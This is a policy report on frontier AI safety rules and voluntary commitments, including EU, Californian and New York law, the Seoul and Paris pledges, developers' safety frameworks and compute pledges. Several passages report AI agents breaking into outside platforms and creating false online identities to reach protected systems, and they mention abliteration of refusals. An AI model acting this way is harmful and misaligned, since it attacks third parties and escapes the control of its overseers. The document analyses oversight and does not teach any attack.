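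This exception suits a developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested. Repeating the full outside evaluation would occupy scarce evaluators and probably reveal little. The exception is much less useful for a new flagship model, which customers buy because it can do more than the last one.

The quick benchmark is the weak point because, if it misses a dangerous ability, the two models get the same score and nobody outside the company looks further. Small increases in dangerous abilities could also add up if a developer compared each model with its immediate predecessor instead of one that outsiders had examined, a known problem in medical device approval.

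A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. This rule is reasonable because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a small company shouldn't have to cancel a product because they are all busy. But the developer writes the call and sets the pay, access and publication terms, and poor terms could leave it with no applicants. A leading developer would find this exemption hard to use honestly, since specialist firms and government institutes already test leading models.

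### Disclosure laws in the American states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations needs testing in the EU but falls outside the Californian law. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards this total, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

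A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, when it would act and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The EU's research exclusion leaves it unclear whether EU rules cover some of that use. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic information about a model and report critical safety incidents.

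SB 53 does not list the tests a company must run or specify an acceptable result. A company can therefore comply by following a framework that promises little, and it can truthfully report that no outsider took part in the testing. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the broader claim that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is a fair criticism of the Californian law but too strong for the European one, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them.

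The Californian penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be $600 million. If delaying a launch would cost such a company more than $1 million a day, a single fine may not change its decision about when to launch, although the damage to its reputation might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Removing the ban weakened the law far more than any exemption did. Developers must report safety incidents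 within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Illinois has since passed SB 315. OpenAI treats the three state laws as evidence of a consensus that Congress could adopt nationally. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy group, is less convinced because the state laws, the European Code and companies' voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Turning them into one rule would require much new drafting, and legislators could add or remove exemptions at each step.

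### Deference to federal rules

SB 53 already defers to the federal government in places. California may accept an incident report made under a federal rule if that rule is at least as strict as its own, which mainly prevents duplicate paperwork. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exemption could matter more for military models, because the contract's terms may be secret and the public would not know which of the law's duties they had overridden.

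A much larger change would come from preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the provisions that the state laws share into federal law and then preempting the state laws. Evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would be mandatory before a model's release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and a government could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget without changing the law.

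Khan is also concerned about timing. There are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or how far AI speeds up its own development. If Congress ended the state laws before CAISI had such methods, developers would for a time have neither the old duties nor any workable new ones. ARI would therefore have Congress preempt state laws only after enacting strong federal standards, and only in the areas those standards cover. Preemption would benefit companies by giving them one set of rules instead of as many as fifty, but they lose little by waiting until the federal tests are ready.

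The federal government has acted without such a law. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Unlike the state disclosure laws, these interventions affected releases directly, but they depended on the administration in office, which could decide not to intervene next time.

### Seoul, 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to assess its models' risks and publish a safety framework. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, companies would not develop or deploy a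 model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

This is an outcome floor and, on its face, the most demanding promise in any of the pledges. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, so two companies could keep the same commitment while accepting very different dangers.

The commitments also require companies to be open about how they carry them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The exception does not excuse companies from testing, but without the details, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has tested properly.

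### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. In a passage quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

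Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates when a foreign investment threatens national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike out the Accord's central wording, that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, because nobody could prove a breach. The companies make a firmer promise to meet regularly and set standards. The text quoted by Republic World also describes them as "committed" to the controls and audits, which is somewhat stronger than a statement of belief but still carries no penalty.

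The auditor's task is limited too, because it only checks whether the controls work as the company intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company with modest controls could pass its audit while one with stricter controls failed, so a leading developer hardly needs an exemption from the duty.

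### The Paris call

The Paris Declaration of November 2026, also known as the Paris call, contains some stronger wording. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Where a country has no such standards, there is nothing to comply with, so the commitment adds most in countries that already regulate AI.

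The text on Government.nl qualifies the developers' promise to support outside evaluation with the words "appropriate and proportionate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already uses outside evaluators could read the second phrase as permission to carry on as before, in which case the promise would not lead to any additional evaluation.

Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use, but only for operations within their control. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The declaration also mentions "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they promise no particular test or safeguard.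 Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also points out that the signatories have no common risk limits.

Sources differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. However, El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his country had decided not to sign because it was too early to settle on a particular approach. If he is right, eight of the nine governments on the Dutch list signed.

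There is no such doubt about the absence of the United States and China, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reports. Among companies, the coverage of the various texts looks like this:

| Developer | EU Code of Practice (August 2025) | Seoul (May 2024) | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
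| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. The AI Act covers any of these developers that puts a qualifying model on the European market, whether or not it signed the Code.

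### Small developers

Testing has fixed costs. Suppose a serious set of tests costs $2 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $10 million. If both had to pay, the small company might give up or sell itself to the large one. That would leave fewer competitors and fewer independent groups with the skill to question the leading companies' safety claims.

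Neither revenue nor computing power measures danger directly, and revenue is the worse guide. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company in that position could afford extensive tests, yet California would not count it as a large developer. California also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company that first passes $500 million in 2026 would not face the heavier duties until 2027.

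Computing power is a better guide but misses efficient developers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that competed with leading American models when it appeared in December 2024, shows how. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of parameters in use for each piece of text, and then by the number of pieces of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

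That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission could still designate such a model, but California would have to change its definition to cover it.

In its blueprint, OpenAI promises not to burden start-ups. But as Khan observes, the blueprint does not define the threshold or settle who pays for compliance, so a growing company could face costly tests just as it reached the frontier. One remedy is to keep the tests and change who pays. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. If government assessors also tested the occasional small company for free, cost would not be much of a reason to exempt it. Regulators would still need a low-cost check to identify which small companies to test.

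### Open models and research

Supporters of open models argue that safety researchers can examine such models without the developer's permission. Universities and small companies can also build on them instead of paying one of a few large suppliers. Heavy documentation requirements could discourage volunteers from publishing anything, with little gain in safety if the model is weak.

These are good reasons to reduce paperwork, but they do not justify skipping tests of a highly capable model. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after finding a fault but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The AI Act broadly reflects this by exempting open developers from documentation but not from tests for systemic risk. The tests should also include attempts to remove the safeguards, because someone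 will probably try after release.

Exempting early research is more reasonable. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and requiring approval for each experiment would delay all research, including safety research. The justification weakens once a model can operate computers or the company relies on it for daily work. At that point, the model's abilities and access are a better basis for requiring tests than its release date. California moves in this direction by requiring developers to summarize the risks from internal use, though it lets them choose how to assess those risks.

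### Secrets and armed forces

Some test results are dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, and a description of a weakness in the model's safeguards would help someone exploit it. Companies also have legitimate commercial secrets, which competitors could use without sharing the cost of the research.

But these exceptions are often worded broadly enough that companies could also use them to hide embarrassing results. California allows redactions for trade secrets and security, among other reasons, but the developer must explain them and keep the unredacted information for five years. OpenAI's blueprint would allow redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan would have companies file a confidential unredacted copy with a regulator and let an official settle disputes over what they withhold.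 This would protect real secrets with few drawbacks. A company could still object that a government might leak the document, but the same is true of much of the information that drug and aircraft makers already give their regulators.

The military exclusion has a legal basis that the other exemptions lack. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not simply extend the AI Act to every military model. Governments also fear that inspectors would reveal military capabilities to an enemy.

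Military models may need as much testing as other models, because a model that finds weaknesses in enemy networks could do great damage if someone stole it or if it acted outside its instructions. Governments could exclude foreign inspectors while still requiring an independent body with security clearance to run the tests. They could also confirm to other countries that the tests had taken place without disclosing the results, though those countries would have to take much of this on trust. The Paris Declaration does not mention armed forces, so governments can disagree about whether it covers them.

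### Which clauses could release a leading developer

In the table below, "leading developer" means a company with large revenue that sells a frontier model to the public. A company that keeps its best model private, or works only for a military, qualifies for more exemptions.

| Type | Clause | Could it release a leading developer from testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | EU presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Unlikely; the Commission can also designate models below it |
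| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, California and New York | No for established companies; yes for one with little revenue or an unusually efficient method |
| Exemption | EU exclusion for systems with exclusively military or security uses | Yes, for a separate military version |
| Exemption | EU exclusion for research before market release | Possibly, for models that the company only uses itself |
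| Exemption | EU documentation relief for open-source models | No; it ends when a model has systemic risk |
| Exemption | No outside evaluation if a search finds no evaluator, EU Code | Only from outside evaluation, and rarely if the search is genuine |
| Exemption | Outside evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate", Paris | Yes, from outside evaluation, on the company's own judgement |
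| Carve-out | Californian duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Possibly, for work under that contract |
| Carve-out | Information withheld as sensitive, Seoul and California | No, but outsiders may be unable to check the tests |
| Credit | Evaluation "consistent with existing practices", Paris | Yes, from doing anything new |
| Deferral | EU date of 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 | Only for old models, unless an update counts as the same model |
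| Equivalence clause | "Similarly safe or safer" models, EU Code | From outside evaluation of minor versions; rarely for a new flagship |
| Equivalence clause | Federal incident reports in place of Californian ones | No; it concerns reporting |
| No binding duty | Companies "should" implement four layers of control, White House Accord | Yes; the Accord has no penalty for any signatory |

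## What developers have done under their own safety commitments

Developers' records on their own safety commitments are the most direct evidence on an AI safety minimum. They can show whether a company kept its word, but not what it would do under a binding rule, because a penalty would change its choices. A company that skips a voluntary test might run it to avoid a fine, while one that now tests extensively might cut back to the minimum the rule requires. Companies also choose what to promise, so a good record may only mean that they promised what they already planned to do.

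### Safety policies and competitor clauses

In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025.

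Under most of these commitments, the company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the company can't provide that protection, it should hold the model back. Holding a model back can be the most expensive step, and fewer companies commit to it. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates.

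Some policies also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself would decide whether each of these conditions was met. Its reason for the clause, which is plausible, was that its safeguards can prevent less harm once someone else has released an equally dangerous model.

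Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It argued that the measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them. Under this wording, Google DeepMind could decline to adopt the protocols because a rival has weaker ones, even if that rival has released nothing dangerous.

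A threshold can have the same effect without mentioning competitors. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to the text that METR quotes. Once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, a new Meta model may no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe. OpenAI avoided this problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by other companies do not change the result.

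With competitor clauses, one company's exception can trigger another's. If three developers have such a clause and one drops its safeguards, the second may relax its own, and the third can then cite both as reasons to do the same. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would slow this decline but not stop it. In an international agreement, such a clause would lower the minimum whenever a party broke it.

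Anthropic made the largest change. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. By October 2024, a footnote qualified this pledge by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

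The argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the field, whose absence would hardly slow anyone down. It's weaker for a leader, because rivals may be copying its methods or racing because of it. The argument also applies only to acting alone, so a company that makes it should find a minimum that binds every developer easier to accept than a unilateral promise. Anthropic has asked for a common rule of this kind.

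### Scores for compliance

Several groups have tried to score the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), examined commitments that predate the 2026 Accord. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, on matters such as testing before release, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later. Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific criteria and checked all sixteen companies' public disclosures against them.

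The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of this security. The company may still have good security, since it has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can confirm, and companies probably do more than that.

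The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire on 35 indicators, and outside experts graded eight developers. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over future systems. The overall grades appear below, next to what METR found in the same companies' policies that month.

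| Developer | Overall grade | Would halt release? | Would halt development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D | Yes | No |
| Meta | D | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | D | No published policy | No published policy |
| DeepSeek | D | No published policy | No published policy |
| Alibaba | D− | No published policy | No published policy |

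Meta had made the same two written promises as the three leaders, but the panel gave it the same grade as DeepSeek, which had published no safety policy. The grades cover much more than safety policies and depend on the panel's judgement, so the comparison is rough. Even so, counting the clauses in each company's policy would give a very different ranking.

Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments and four joined later, so twenty had promised to publish a safety framework. According to METR's list, twelve of them (60%) had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu AI were among the eight that had not. The signatories had also made a harder commitment, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Only six (30%) had a written policy with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

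### When a definition decides whether a report is due

A company can also stay within a safety commitment by deciding that the commitment does not cover a particular model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3 model. In May, OpenAI opened a website with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

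The White House commitments of 2023 partly support OpenAI's position. They covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which they illustrated with GPT-4 and other models of that time. GPT-4.1 was covered if "current" means July 2023, because it clearly outperformed GPT-4, but not if the frontier moves with each new release, because stronger models already existed. The second reading would exempt most releases, since only a model that beats every other one would need a report.

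A less capable model is not always safer. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that it gave malicious answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI's definition compared models by intelligence, which would not reveal a difference like this.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google told critics that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

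Calling a release experimental is reasonable when a few hundred testers have access, but less so when anyone can use the model, because the public then faces the risks without the report. The label could still matter under California's SB 53, which requires a report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. The law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. A company would struggle to fit a release to millions of people into that exception, but it is less clear whether a large preview for selected customers would qualify.

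SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which has already turned one such dispute into a legal question. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied the safeguards that its framework seemed to require against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers don't intend. OpenAI answered that its own wording was ambiguous, that it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

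Companies also have a reason to promise less when their commitments are legally binding. As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use. The reason may be innocent, since a company might want to try ambitious practices without risking a fine each time it revises them. In either case, a regulator who read only the legal document could underestimate what Anthropic does, and could not enforce the voluntary policy.

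### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. Shapira described the pledge more generously at the time, writing in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the team would get 20% of the company's computing resources.

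A pledge of a fixed number of chips is a weak minimum for a fast-growing company, even if the company delivers every chip, because the pledged share shrinks as the company's stock grows. Suppose a company has 100 chips when it pledges a fifth of them, and its stock doubles every year. Four years later it has 1,600 chips, and the 20 it pledged are only 1.25% of the total. A fifth of all its computing power would be 320 chips.

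Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge of computing power to the team and had turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to the magazine. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

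This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, though Leike's public statement supports it. The pledge's four-year period does not end until July 2027. OpenAI has grown so much since 2023 that its recent safety work may already have used more computing power than the pledge required, though the team that was meant to receive it no longer exists. The pledge set no yearly amounts, no method of counting and no auditor, so the team had no means of enforcing it.

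Staff numbers are another possible measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Platformer later reported, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that the company had closed a seven-person team that promoted its stated mission and moved the members to other teams. The second case is weaker evidence, because they may have continued to do similar work.

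### Safety spending in 2026

OpenAI moved more resources to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Sam Altman, quoted by thezvi, said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems that monitor its models. The phrase "a lot" does not specify the share of compute, which could be 2% or 20%.

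*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the overhead of the new monitoring. The 20% applies only to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If that is 30 units out of a company's 100, monitoring adds 6 units. The figure also varies a lot with the type of work. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* mistakes it for the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety, but the article itself corrects this.

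Whether those 6 units should count towards a spending floor is debatable. Monitoring can stop a model from attacking someone else's computers, a clear safety benefit. But OpenAI would have strong reasons to pay for it even without a rule, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Researchers also learn less about building safer models from monitoring than from experiments designed for that purpose. If monitoring counted without limit, a company could meet the floor largely by running more agents and monitoring them.

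Anthropic is no more precise about its share. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them. His essay of 30 November gave more detail. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that over the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

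These transfers probably matter more than the same number of new hires, because they also take people away from capability work. To calculate the share of Anthropic's technical staff working on safety, one would also need to know how many technical staff it has and how many already worked on safety. "Related work" also includes securing model weights, which protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public.

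Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met. He denies that any incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still not good enough in January.

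Anthropic paused pretraining of its latest AI model for six weeks over safety concerns. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without any progress would set Anthropic back as much as twelve weeks at the old pace. The actual setback is smaller because only pretraining stopped.

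Outsiders cannot check most of what developers have done under these commitments. They can see when a model goes on sale, but not when its training would otherwise have begun. They do not know how much safety work a company would have done anyway, or which projects it counts. Published accounts reveal little more. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety and capability research. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company that can reassign chips this freely could devote a set share of them to safety on the day of an inspection and use the same chips for something else the next week.

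Access inside the company gave evaluators more to work with: METR could make its estimate because Anthropic let its researchers study internal data and interview staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their work will not necessarily cover how OpenAI divides its computing power. thezvi welcomes the evaluators at both companies but says they have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

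### Access for Britain's testers

A government can also weaken voluntary testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but no law requires American companies to provide them. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of a Telegraph report. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters, so these details depend on the Telegraph's report.

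The institute's tests do find problems. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* mentions a test in which an agent created false online identities to get into protected systems. The institute can still run such tests after a release, but by then the public is already exposed to any problems they find.

A company that followed the American request would not have broken any promise. The Seoul commitments call for sharing only "as appropriate", and a company could easily say that sharing against its own government's wishes was not appropriate. The request therefore worked as an exemption from foreign testing, though no legislature had debated it and it was not written down in any text. The reversal was just as informal, so this administration or the next could change its mind again.

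There may be good reasons to restrict foreign access. An unreleased model can be a military asset, and each additional tester increases the risk of theft. If American officials tested the models themselves, other countries would have to trust results from a government that has an interest in its own companies' success. An international minimum would need to settle whether a state may refuse foreign testers, because a duty on developers does little to protect other countries if the developers' home government can tell them to ignore it.

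### Restraint without a rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both did more in 2026 than any law required. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

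In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. But the deal would cover only models already on the market, so it could not replace testing before release.

The same companies have fallen short mostly in being open and in keeping earlier promises. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports that OpenAI confirmed a third case of its agents hacking an outside platform, a German-language wiki, only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI accepted that it had to change how and when it reports such incidents. The Insider reports that when OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, it would not say when the slowdown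 had begun or would end. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned in protest. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the companies are not "being nearly careful enough". ARI, which campaigns for mandatory rules, accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, within the past two years.

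A company can delay a dangerous model in good faith and still hide an embarrassing incident. But developers mostly showed restraint when it also served their own interests. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another business, which no company could let happen often without harming itself. Anthropic's delay came days after its stock market debut, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not punish the decision. Both companies also kept selling new frontier models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to Actualno.

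Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic do not think voluntary restraint is enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common but wants mandatory shared safety standards to replace them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that the public should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Both would benefit from rules that also slowed their rivals, which is a reason for some caution about their motives but not evidence that they are wrong.

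A binding minimum adds less when developers already restrain themselves. A law requiring a six-week delay in November 2026 would have changed nothing at Anthropic, which had already chosen that delay. A binding minimum would make a difference for developers that did not slow down, and for Anthropic and OpenAI in a year when slowing down would mean losing the lead.

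## What formal models predict for a safety minimum

Economists and computer scientists have used game theory to study how companies might react to a binding minimum. In their models, each player chooses its best option given what the others will do, and the modeller can add a minimum and calculate how the choices change. The results depend on the assumptions, so the models are more useful for finding ways a minimum could go wrong than for forecasting how much good it would do.

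### A floor on one part of the supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a chain of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist, such as a firm that turns the model into a medical assistant, can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. Before either company acts, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. Penalties are high enough that neither company breaks the rule, but either can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

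In the simplest version, the developer pays b² to reach a safety level of b, the specialist pays (s − b)² to raise it from b to s, and revenue equals s. If they split the revenue evenly, an extra unit of safety brings each company half a unit of revenue, and each stops investing when more safety would cost it more than that per unit. The developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the finished product reaches 0.50.

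Suppose the regulator requires 0.49 for the finished product, slightly less than the companies already achieve, and nothing from the developer. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist pays 0.49², or 0.240, to comply and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The developer saves its whole cost and earns 0.245 instead of 0.188, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

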